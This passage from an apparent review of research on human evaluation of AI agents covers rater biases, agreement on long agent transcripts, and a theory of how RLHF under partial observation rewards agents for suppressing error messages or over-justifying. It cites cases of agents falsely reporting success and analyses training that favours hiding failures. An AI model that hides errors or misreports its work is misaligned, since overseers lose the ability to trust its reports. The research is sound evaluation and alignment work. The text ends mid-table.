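MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that people compare an action with what the agent usually does. Their formula is

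A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the return expected after the action and V is the return expected if the agent behaves as it currently does. (The advantage in the previous section compared an action with the best one available.) The detour improves on a bad dog's habits, so it earns a reward, and it is a step down for a good dog. But it is exactly what an alright dog always does, so by this formula it should have scored about zero, and people punished it harder than anything else. Some of them were probably comparing the dog with the shortest route, or were annoyed that it had learned nothing from two rounds of feedback.

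Whatever standard trainers use, it changes as the agent learns. If they stop praising an action once the agent has mastered it, a method like TAMER may treat the drop in praise as a sign that the action has become worse, and the agent can unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method that avoids this problem. It uses feedback to make an action more or less likely than it is now, so the agent's behavior doesn't change when trainers give no feedback.

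Developers who collect ratings over many months could run into the same difficulty. A migration that impressed a rater in January may look ordinary by June, and a reward model trained on scores from both months would then be trained on inconsistent scores. Side-by-side comparisons should be less affected, since the rater judges both runs at once, probably by the same standard.

### The worst moment and the last one

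None of this shows that raters neglect later consequences. The well-prepared raters in Knox and colleagues' delivery task looked ahead at least somewhat.

A different bias distorts how raters judge what they have already seen. When people look back on an experience, they judge it far more by its most intense moment and its final moment than by its length. Psychologists call the influence of those two moments the "peak-end rule" and the disregard for length "duration neglect".

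The classic demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993). Thirty-two people each went through two trials. In the short one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long one, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but a little less so. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more.

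Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results from this literature in *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* People's overall verdicts on an experience had a correlation of 0.58 with its peak and end, which accounts for about a third of the variation in verdicts. The duration of the experience had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did, so the evidence that people ignore duration is stronger than the evidence that they judge by the peak and end in particular.

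In most of this research, people report their own pleasure or pain, whereas a person reading the log of a migration is judging somebody else's work and can still consult the log. Research on labelling is somewhat closer to the log reader's situation. *PREFAB* (2026), which develops a less laborious way for people to label their own emotions during an activity, cites a study by Scharbert and colleagues in which the peak and the end strongly influenced the labels people gave afterwards.

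*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) used videos of robots. People watched a story with either a positive or a negative peak and end, then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of the robots in it. They offered an average of 512 yen after the positive version and 409 after the negative one (p = 0.039). The experiment measured generosity towards a robot, not how well people thought it had worked.

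### Judging a long record by its end

Voters face a task more like a rater's, since they must give one verdict on several years of someone else's performance. *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (Huber, Hill and Lenz, 2012) reduced that task to a simple game. Players received payments from an incumbent over a series of rounds, then decided whether to keep the incumbent or take a replacement. The researchers told players to weigh all the rounds equally and gave them a financial incentive to do so.

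Players still gave too much weight to the latest rounds, especially if they learned only shortly beforehand that they would have to choose. Rhetoric that directed their attention to recent performance had the same effect. A lottery result unrelated to the incumbent also influenced their decisions. The payments were plain numbers and every round counted the same, so neither a complicated record nor a reasonable difference in priorities can explain the results.

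Raters of AI agents often work in similar conditions. The operations manager didn't follow the migration overnight and started judging it only when she opened the report at nine. Much of what she read was the agent's own account of how well the job had ended, which could steer her attention much as the rhetoric did in the game. A paid annotator who knows from the start that they will have to rate the run may do better.

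Overweighting the end may also be fairly easy to correct. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found that American voters mean to judge a president on economic growth over the whole term, but use the final year because it comes to mind more easily. When people were shown the figure for the whole term, they stopped giving the final year extra weight.

There is also evidence that people judge poorly more because they are misinformed than because they are short-sighted. *More misinformed than myopic*, a survey study of the 2012 US presidential election, found that voters were no more accurate about recent economic conditions than about conditions over a longer period. The period they considered also had no consistent effect on whether they held the president to account. If this applies to raters too, drawing their attention to the early part of a log will help less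 than making sure they understand the log.

In the game, each round of payments was over once the player had received it, but the last state of an agent's run determines what happens next. A rater who gives the end extra weight may therefore be making a forecast, as bootstrapped return describes. To tell such a forecast from a bias, a researcher would need to know how much the end should count given the rater's own goals. Huber and colleagues knew how much it should count in their game because they had set the payments themselves.

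### What a sum of rewards makes of such raters

Most reward models that score a clip step by step add up the scores. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) does this especially transparently. Its method sorts the agent's situations into a few types, gives each type a score, and multiplies that score by the number of steps the agent spends in that type of situation. Since nobody knows in advance which steps the rater cared about, the method starts by giving every step an equal share of the credit.

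A reward model that adds up steps can learn the wrong values if the rater judges a run by its peak and end. Suppose run A consists of ten clumsy steps, each worth −5 points, and run B has the same ten steps followed by five milder ones, each worth −2. The true totals are −50 and −60, so A is better. A rater who averages the worst step and the last one scores A at −5 and B at −3.5, and prefers B. To fit that choice, the reward model must give the five extra steps a positive total, although each one does harm. Training an agent on this reward model would then encourage it to end its runs with more such steps.

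Comparing runs of equal length prevents this mistake but not a related one. If two runs contain the same steps in a different order, their total scores are equal whatever score the model assigns to each step, so the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. The algorithm will therefore treat a rater who prefers the run with the better ending as inconsistent. If certain steps, such as writing a summary, tend to come last, the model can fit the rater's choices by overvaluing those steps wherever they occur.

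Bewley and Lecue discuss the peak-end rule in an appendix to their study of how to make learned rewards readable. As a precaution, they played their videos in a loop to reduce the rule's influence. A looped clip has no obvious last moment, but its worst moment is as noticeable as before. Looping suits a clip of a few seconds, but raters won't read a 30,000-line log repeatedly.

Another option is to build the rater's habits into the algorithm. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does this for people who step in to correct a robot. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse until the person intervenes. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes that it looks steadily better up to some moment and then declines, and the algorithm estimates that moment.

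A model that gives a whole transcript a single score, as is usual for chatbots, doesn't have to add up scores for individual steps. It could learn that raters care most about the ending and predict their scores correctly. Training an agent on those predictions would then pass on the raters' bias.

### What an algorithm can learn from short-sighted people

If people are myopic, an algorithm designed to account for this might be able to correct for it. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined this using simulated people with goals chosen by the researchers. For a person who plans perfectly, the value of a state is the reward r from the best action plus the value V of the next state, discounted by the factor γ. The paper changes this rule to produce three kinds of myopia. The table applies them to a reward of 10 points delayed by five steps, with settings chosen to make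 the differences visible.

| Simulated person | Rule | Present value of the 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted | r + γV, with γ = 0.99 | 9.5 |
| Discounts heavily | r + γV, with γ = 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Plans only a few steps ahead | ignores everything after step 3 | 0 |
| Discounts hyperbolically | (r + V) / (1 + kV), with k = 0.1 | 1.7 |

If offered 2 points immediately instead, only the far-sighted person would wait for the 10 points. Under the hyperbolic rule, most of the loss comes early. The first step of delay lowers the value from 10 to 5, while the fifth lowers it only from 2 to 1.7. Chan and colleagues also modelled an extreme form of duration neglect, in which people care only about the best single moment. Such a person prefers one reward of 5 to three rewards of 4.

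An algorithm was then used to infer each simulated person's goals from their actions. When it was given the person's bias, it often learned more from biased people than from perfect planners. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goals were. The algorithm gave their true goals a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, and the probability rose to about 50%.

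When the algorithm instead assumed that biased people were far-sighted and made only random mistakes, it could do worse than if it had never observed them. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The algorithm infers that the two rewards are worth nearly the same to them. An algorithm that made this assumption about a short-sighted operations manager would infer that she doesn't mind wrong invoices.

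The assumption about a person's bias doesn't need to be exactly right. In many cases the algorithm needed only the type of bias, not its strength, and assuming the wrong kind of myopia still worked better than assuming none. But the simulated people acted and did not rate anyone, and each had a single bias that the researchers had written as a formula, which nobody has for a real rater.

### How much of this applies to agent runs?

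Researchers have tested very little of this on people who rate the work of AI agents. The delivery van and virtual dog studies come closest, and both involved a few moves on a small grid. The evidence on peaks, endings and duration comes almost entirely from studies of people's own experiences and of elections. A good ending probably improves the rating of a long agent run, but we don't know how large the effect is or whether it persists when raters can scroll back through the record.

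Researchers could test whether the timing of a fault affects ratings with a simple experiment, placing the same fault near the beginning, in the middle or at the end of otherwise identical runs and comparing the ratings. Myopia about what happens after the run needs a different test, because a rater who ignores a consequence may not have foreseen it. Researchers would have to tell some raters that the invoices will be wrong next month and see how much lower they rate the run. When users praise an exchange and later regret it, their complaints don't show whether they were short-sighted or just uninformed.

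## What do people catch and miss in a long agent run?

In the delivery van and virtual dog studies, a rater could take in a whole clip at a glance. More recently, several research groups have asked people to read complete records of AI agent runs, some hundreds of steps long. Most of these groups wanted reliable labels for testing automated judges and measured agreement between readers only as a quality check, but those checks are still the most direct evidence on what people notice in a long run.

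Most of the studies report a statistic called kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 runs. If they picked those runs at random, they would both pass about 81 and both fail about 1, so they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 91 runs, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means that 91% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

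### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, gave 22 computer science students the records of failed agent runs on tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites. The runs averaged 156 steps, and most involved a small team of agents. For each run, a student named the agent responsible for the failure and the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which no later step repaired. The students knew that every run had failed. They had AI-written summaries of the activity to help them navigate the original record, but they had to base their answers on the record itself.

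When two students read the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons. Two people would almost never pick the same step out of 156 by luck, so kappa is about 0.4. They agreed on the responsible agent more often, 66.1% of the time, but that question has far fewer possible answers.

About half of the pairs of students (50.3%) chose steps no more than five apart, 38.1% chose steps more than 20 apart, and only about 12% fell in between. So when two students disagreed, they had usually picked different events.

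In one trip-planning run, an agent read a nightly price for lodging as the price for two nights. Later steps based the budget on that figure, and a check corrected an unrelated arithmetic error but did not correct the lodging total. Under the study's definition, the run went wrong when the agent first recorded the price. A reader who works backwards from the end reaches the failed check first and could easily stop there.

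Most of these disagreements probably don't reflect differences of interpretation, though some may. Two experts reviewed the conflicting answers, and the final quality control discarded only 60 of 1,200 runs for having an ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported answer. If each of the other runs has one right answer, at least one student missed it whenever a pair disagreed.

The decisive error was also far from the end of the run, with a median of 48 steps after it and more than 100 in 28% of runs. The retailer's operations manager would have a harder task than these students, because nobody has told her that the migration contains an error.

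### Judging the result and judging the work

For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues hired outside raters to judge 106 whole runs by a small web-browsing agent. At least two raters read each run, after training on ten practice runs with model answers. Each rater judged the outcome, meaning whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process, meaning how well the agent had worked given what it could control. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome.

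Pairs of raters agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of runs (kappa 0.57) and on the process in 72.8% (kappa 0.45). Rosset and colleagues conclude that process is more subjective. That is plausible, since raters judging the process must decide which setbacks were the agent's fault and how much each one matters. But raters disagreed on process in 28 of the 103 runs and on outcome in 21, a difference small enough that chance could explain much of it.

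Raters also scored each run from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria for the task. Their scores differed by 0.21 on average. When the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail with a cut-off of 0.8, kappa dropped to 0.36, because many pairs of fairly similar scores fell on opposite sides of the cut-off.

### Missed evidence or deference?

After the raters had given their verdicts, Rosset and colleagues showed them an automated checker's verdict and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. The raters then changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

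One rater's written comments suggest that at least some of the changes corrected real oversights:

- An agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, so the rater trusted the result, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered list.
- Another agent had to list neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. It found the right page and extracted the names, but never gave them to the user.
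- A third agent listed the services available at several parcel collection points. They sounded like normal services for that company, so the rater accepted them. No screenshot showed any of them.

Anyone can verify these errors by opening the right screenshot, so the rater didn't have to rely on the checker's word. The rater attributed the misses to a habit of crediting workflows that looked methodical and "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge". Most of the misses came near the end of the run, when the agent chose or reported its answer.

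The direction of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checker was much stricter than the raters. The published error rates imply that it failed about 18 of the roughly 30 runs that raters had passed, and passed only about 4 of the runs that they had failed. A rater who simply deferred to the checker would therefore also have switched mostly from success to failure. Of the 34 changes, 33 moved towards the checker's verdict, and asking people whether they agree with a stated verdict may encourage them to say yes.

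Even after reading the checker's reasoning, the raters passed about 6 runs that it had failed, down from about 18 before.

At this stage, raw agreement between raters rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Kappa fell because so many verdicts were now failures that chance agreement rose from about 53% to about 63%. The drop is therefore not a sign that the checker confused the raters, and it is weak evidence on whether they deferred to it. To find out whether raters deferred to the checker or were persuaded by its evidence, researchers would have to show them some wrong critiques and count how many they accept, which this study did not do.

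People can overrule an AI judge. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had reviewers look for hallucinations (claims or actions with no basis in the evidence) in 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. The paper describes the review as blind, but each file contained an AI judge's verdict, which the instructions told reviewers to ignore at first. The reviewers still disagreed with the judge on 48 of 224 runs. They cleared 36 runs that the judge had flagged and found hallucinations that it had missed in the other 12. The reported kappa of 0.456 measures agreement between the judge and the reviewers, not among the reviewers.

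The reviewers also reported faults that the judge seldom noticed. They found a conclusion that did not follow from its premises in 21 runs, and the judge flagged that fault in only 4 of them. The reviewers themselves had difficulty with runs that began with sound reasoning and then used the wrong tool midway, especially when the agent still reached the correct answer.

### Why some raters agree almost perfectly

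Other studies report much higher agreement. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored 50 single turns from 25 tasks on goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Kappa was 0.874. The experts saw the run only up to the turn they were scoring, and they had written descriptions of what each score meant for that task. For example, in a task reconciling three sales files, an agent that read all three in a single call could earn top marks for efficiency, while one that read the same file twice belonged in the middle.

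For *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two people read the complete records of 216 runs and label each as safe, unsafe or a technical failure. They agreed on 210, or 97.2%. The paper gives no kappa, but it would probably be around 0.9 if the sampled runs were safe about as often as those agents' runs in general. These raters also had criteria written for each case. For example, when an agent was asked to book theatre seats for "the product leads", the criteria required it to notice that nobody had specified who those people were.

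Long runs do not always lead to the poor agreement seen in the root-cause study. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), raters agreed almost perfectly on runs of up to hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* split each computer task into an ordered list of subgoals, about nine on average. For every step, raters recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Kappa for completion was 0.940, which is hard to reach because most steps complete no subgoal and chance agreement is therefore high.

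A list of criteria doesn't guarantee agreement either. Rosset and colleagues' raters had one, and their kappa was at most 0.57. The table lists the studies in rough order of agreement. It includes Pisupati and colleagues' study of flagged errors, described below, which used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with more than two raters.

| Question for the raters | What they read | Agreement |
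|---|---|---|
| Which step introduced the decisive error? | Whole run, 156 steps on average | 40%, kappa about 0.4 |
| How well did the agent work? | Whole web run | 73%, kappa 0.45 |
| Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | Whole web run | 80%, kappa 0.57 |
| Is this flagged error a real one? | Whole run, with the errors marked | Alpha 0.78 |
| How does this turn score against the written descriptions? | Run up to that turn | Kappa 0.87 |
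| Did the agent meet the safety criteria for this case? | Whole run | 97%, kappa probably about 0.9 |
| Did this step complete the listed subgoal? | Whole run, up to hundreds of steps | Kappa 0.94 |

The top and bottom of the table differ most in how much the question leaves the rater to work out. The students in the root-cause study had to search the whole record for an error without knowing what kind it was, then decide whether it was decisive. The subgoal raters knew what to look for at each step and had to answer for every one, so they could not skip the middle of the run.

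This comparison is rough because the studies also differed in their agents, tasks and raters, and none of them varied the question while holding the rest constant. But the differences within single studies show the same pattern. In *OSWorld-Pro*, agreement was lowest (kappa 0.847) on whether a subgoal was feasible. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the screen may not show whether it is. For example, a menu option can seem missing until the agent opens the right sub-menu.

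A narrow question also has a drawback, because its writer has to know in advance what might go wrong. In one of Rosset and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. The task's criteria did not mention the cart, so the checker needed a separate pass to look for unrequested side effects. Two raters with a checklist for the database migration might likewise agree that the agent moved every record and that the tests passed, without looking for truncated addresses.

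### How long it takes to read a run

Badave and colleagues' reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each industrial run. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 minutes for a customer service run and 30 for a data analysis run. It also cites an earlier study in which people needed about two hours for runs on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

Pisupati and colleagues reduced reading time by having an AI judge first mark the steps it considered mistaken. Three data scientists then decided whether each mark was right, wrong, or in the right place for the wrong reason. On the 15 runs that all three read, alpha was 0.78. They did not have to look for errors the judge had missed, and they never saw runs with no marks. The study can therefore show how well people recognise a mistake when it is pointed out, but not how many they would overlook.

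At the other extreme, the subgoal labels in *OSWorld-Pro* took 5 to 20 hours per task. Raters can agree closely on long runs, but labeling one may take a person several days.

Zhang and colleagues don't report reading times, but the run records averaged about 182,000 characters, which would take two hours to read at six characters per word and 250 words per minute. The software repair runs would take about five hours each, and the shortest type of task about 15 minutes. The students submitted 1,343 complete answers, so reading every record in full would have taken each student about 120 hours on average. Much of a record is code and tool output, which people may skim, and the AI-written summaries made skipping easier. Some of the disagreement about where runs went wrong may come from students having read different parts.

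### When every rater misses the same thing

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because people who lack the same fact will make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 migrations include 20 with a visible failure and 30 in which a component failed but the agent's script discarded the error message. Two careful raters both fail the 20 and pass the other 80. They agree on every run, so kappa is 1, yet 30 of the 80 migrations that they passed are broken. A third rater or a majority vote would change nothing. (What training does with such ratings is the subject of the next section.)

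Raters can also make the same mistake when the evidence is in the record. In Rosset and colleagues' study, the 34 changed verdicts reduced the number of runs on which raters disagreed only from 21 to 18. If all the changes had settled existing disagreements, that number would have fallen much further, so roughly 15 or more of them must have concerned runs on which both raters had originally agreed. If the checker was right about those runs, both raters had originally judged them wrongly.

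Human experts also seem to miss some failures when they label agent runs. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts, who agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues later had an expert re-examine 30 runs labeled as successes, and the expert disputed 8 of them (27%). In one, the task was to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress ad whose picture was a phone screenshot.

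The sample was only 30 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The estimate also depends on one expert applying Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, which may be stricter than those the original experts used. Because the expert reviewed only runs that people had marked as successes, the exercise can't show how often people wrongly failed a run.

The same limit applies to automated judges that researchers validate against people. Chen and colleagues' AI evaluator matched the human label on 202 of the 210 runs where both human raters agreed, which is good evidence that it judges the records much as people do. But if both raters missed something, the evaluator would have scored better by missing it too.

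### Taking the agent's word for it

The operations manager relied mostly on the agent's closing report. None of these studies measured how much raters rely on the report, which would require hiding it from some raters and comparing their verdicts with those of the others. The comments from Rosset and colleagues' rater show that it happens. That rater accepted the services at the parcel collection points because they sounded right, although they appeared only in the agent's answer.

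Badave and colleagues describe a case in which only the closing report indicated success. A user asked a team of agents whether the water flow in a cooling unit had shown any anomalies during a certain week. One agent downloaded the sensor data, and another ran the anomaly detection tool, which returned no output. The agent that wrote the summary then told the user that anomalies had been detected. Nothing in that statement looks wrong, and the only evidence against it is an empty field one step earlier, which a reader could miss even in a record of four steps.

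Reviewers found procedural hallucinations in 95 of the 225 industrial runs. Badave and colleagues use this term for cases where an agent skips, reorders or invents a required step, or claims to have completed one it never took. Not all of these cases involved a false claim of success. When reviewers noted where in a step the hallucinations occurred, about a third were in the response, the part that states a result.

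Rosset and colleagues' checker counted claims that contradicted the screenshots or had no basis in them, whether the agent made them during the run or in its final answer. Across three sets of web tasks, it found 0.4 to 0.5 such errors per run for an agent built on GPT-5, and 0.8 to 1.1 for the smaller agent that the human raters had judged. One bad run can contribute several errors, and the counts depend on the checker being right. Both agents are older models, and newer ones may do better.

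Some of these errors are very small. One agent, asked to summarise how well an image-captioning model performed, reported an improvement of 6.2% on a standard measure, but the abstract of the research paper gave 2.8%. The agent had opened that abstract during the run, so the correct number was in the record. To catch the mistake, a rater would have had to doubt an ordinary figure and find the one screenshot that contradicted it.

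## What does training do with ratings based on a partial view?

In the earlier example of 100 migrations, two careful raters agreed on every run but passed 30 broken ones, because the agent's script had discarded the error messages. A reward model trained on their verdicts would score a migration with a hidden failure as highly as one that works. If hiding a failure is easier than preventing it, training on those scores will favour hiding. Lang and colleagues formalised this reasoning mathematically. They also identified a less obvious problem, in which an agent does worse work to look good to a suspicious rater.

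### How good a run looks

The theory keeps most of the standard account of RLHF. The rater has stable goals, compares whole runs and chooses between them by the logistic formula. The agent still sees each state in full, but the rater now sees only the output of an observation function, O, which can be the same for different states.

From these observations, the rater forms a belief about what really happened. Lang and colleagues write B(s′ | o) for the probability that the rater gives to run s′ after seeing observations o. The rater scores a run by averaging the returns of all the runs that could lie behind the observations, weighted by those probabilities:

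G_obs(s) = sum over all possible runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Suppose a working migration is worth 10 points, a migration with a hidden failure is worth −10, and both leave the same clean log. A rater who sees that log and is 90% sure the migration worked gives it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points. That rating is 2 points too low if the migration worked and 18 points too high if it failed.

Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it treats 8 points as the true value of both runs. With unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, up to an added constant, instead of the true return G. Training then searches for the policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs and the true average return J. Their proof requires deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the rater.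 The result also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can misjudge a run in two directions:

overestimation error E⁺ = G_obs − G when the run looks better than it is, otherwise 0

underestimation error E⁻ = G − G_obs when the run looks worse than it is, otherwise 0

The broken migration has an overestimation error of 18, and the working one has an underestimation error of 2. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages over the runs it produces.

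Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy can fail compared with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to raters than the reference does and they overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they do the reference but its true return is lower.

Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so calling an agent "deceptive" does not imply that it intends anything. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour going through last week's work in detail, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

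Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations. If the learned policy looks best to raters but is not truly best, and the truly best policy looks worse to them, then the learned policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For every run, G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

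The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. More overestimation in a policy that looks better is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is worse is called overjustification.

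The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict when they will happen or how bad they will be. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) adds that a worse policy can score highest only if evaluation errors favour it by enough to offset its lower true return. Its observation function also applies to the whole run, so it can describe evaluators who have access to a full record but no time to assess it.

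### How suspicious does the rater need to be?

To see when training goes wrong, Lang and colleagues assign points in the earlier toy example of an agent that installs graphics drivers and can suppress the errors. The agent must then install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. It earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 for installing CUDA. If the CUDA installation fails, it loses 5 points, plus a further r points if it suppressed the error message, because the rater dislikes hidden failures.

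The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after installing the drivers or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let q be the rater's suspicion, the probability they assign to a hidden failure.

Hiding errors makes no difference when the installation succeeds, so only the failures matter. A failure that appears in the log scores 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure leaves the ambiguous log, which the rater scores as

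(1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − q(5 + r)

Honest logging looks better when this is below −4, which happens when

q > 5 / (5 + r)

If the penalty for hiding a failure is 1 point (r = 1), the rater must be more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure before honest logging looks better. The threshold falls to 50% if the penalty is 5 points, and to 10% if it is 45. If the rater doesn't mind hidden failures (r = 0), no level of suspicion makes honest logging look better. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold.

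The table shows average returns when the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1.

| Policy | True return | How it looks at 50% suspicion | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At 50% suspicion, training selects the policy that hides errors, because it looks 1.5 points better than it is and this outweighs the half point it loses in true return. At 90% suspicion, training selects honest logging instead. Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training an agent on the choices of a simulated rater, and the agent switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where the formula predicted.

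Training can also teach an agent to conceal bad luck. In another of their examples, a run sometimes starts in a bad state through no fault of the agent. The next useful step would reveal the bad start, so the policy that looks best to the rater skips that step.

### When suspicion does the harm

The 90% suspicion that produced honest logging becomes harmful if CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose installation succeeds only one time in ten. Attempting it is then worth −2.5 points on average, so the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point. But the suspicious rater thinks the short log probably hides a failure and scores it −4.4. Training therefore leads to overjustification, where the agent attempts the installation and logs any errors, getting a worse result on average but showing the rater that it hid nothing.

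Training doesn't lead to the right policy when raters are less suspicious, either. An agent that tries to install CUDA and hides failures leaves the same log as one that stops, except when the installation succeeds and the log shows it. Hiding failures therefore always looks better to raters than stopping, as long as the installation has any chance of success.

In a second example from the paper, a log with no output has the opposite meaning. An agent has to install Python, a programming language, and then NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. NumPy's installer normally reports only errors, so if the log shows nothing after Python is installed, NumPy may have installed successfully. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which confirms success but produces a long output that the rater would rather not see. Installing Python earns 1 point and installing NumPy earns 5, while a failed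 NumPy installation subtracts 1 and the verbose output subtracts r.

Here the rater's belief depends on how much they trust the agent. If the log contains nothing about NumPy, the rater assigns probability t to the agent having installed it quietly and 1 − t to the agent having stopped after Python. The table again uses a 50% chance of success and r = 1.

| Policy | True return | How it looks at 90% trust | How it looks at 10% trust |
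|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose logging | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The rater with 10% trust gets verbose logging, since the agent gives up half a point of true return to prove that it did the work. The rater with 90% trust gets an agent that never tries to install NumPy, because silence already earns most of the credit and an attempt might produce a visible error. If p is the chance of success, the switch comes at

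t = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

which is 30% in this case. No level of trust selects the quiet installation, which is truly best. At its most successful it leaves the same log as stopping, and when it fails it looks worse.

In this example, too much suspicion loses half a point and too much trust loses two. The example also shows a weakness in the definitions. The agent that stops after Python hasn't justified anything, but it counts as a case of overjustification as well as deceptive inflation because raters never underestimate it and its true return is lower. The definition of overjustification covers any worse policy that raters underestimate less, whether or not the agent spent effort on informing them.

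Overjustification could make the operations manager's job harder. If she gives short migration logs lower ratings because they might conceal something, training may produce agents that write 30,000-line logs, in which the warning about truncated addresses is harder to find.

Raters can't always avoid these problems by answering differently. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions in which no pattern of answers leads training to the best one. The best action and one other normally lead to outcomes that look identical, but the best action occasionally leads to the third action's outcome, which looks different. If raters favour the shared appearance, training selects the action that always produces it, and if they favour the other appearance, training selects the third action.

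### Can training correct for the rater's beliefs?

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it interprets the ratings incorrectly. The second half of the theory is about what an algorithm could learn if it were given exactly what the rater would believe after every possible set of observations.

The training algorithm could sometimes infer the rater's goals from these ratings. In the NumPy example, suppose the algorithm is given the rater's belief that a silent log has a 90% chance of being a quiet installation and a 10% chance of being a run that stopped after Python. The rater scores the silent log at 5.5 points. Using other runs whose logs have only one possible explanation, the algorithm can work out that stopping after Python is worth 1 point. If x is the value of a quiet installation, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6, which matches the rater's actual value.

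The CUDA example does not allow this. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent told the computer to discard errors, so the rater's scores depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, the scores would be the same if both were worth 10 points, or if success with honest logging were worth −80 and success with error hiding were worth 100. An algorithm that inferred the second pair of values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the rater.

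Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. A change to the returns belongs to it if it meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the rater's beliefs after every possible set of observations, so that the rater's choices stay the same. It must also be something that rewards for individual states could add up to. In symbols, the ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ

where B is the table of the rater's beliefs, ker B is the set of changes that average to zero under them, and im Γ is the set of returns that can arise from adding up state rewards. Comparisons determine the true returns, up to an added constant, only if the one change that meets both conditions is no change at all.

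They tested the idea on four versions of the examples with a simulated rater, setting r to 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's beliefs | Truly best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicion | hides errors | hides errors | logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicion | tries and logs errors | stops after the drivers | stops after the drivers |
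| NumPy, 50% | 90% trust | stops after Python | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% trust | installs with verbose logging | installs quietly | installs quietly |

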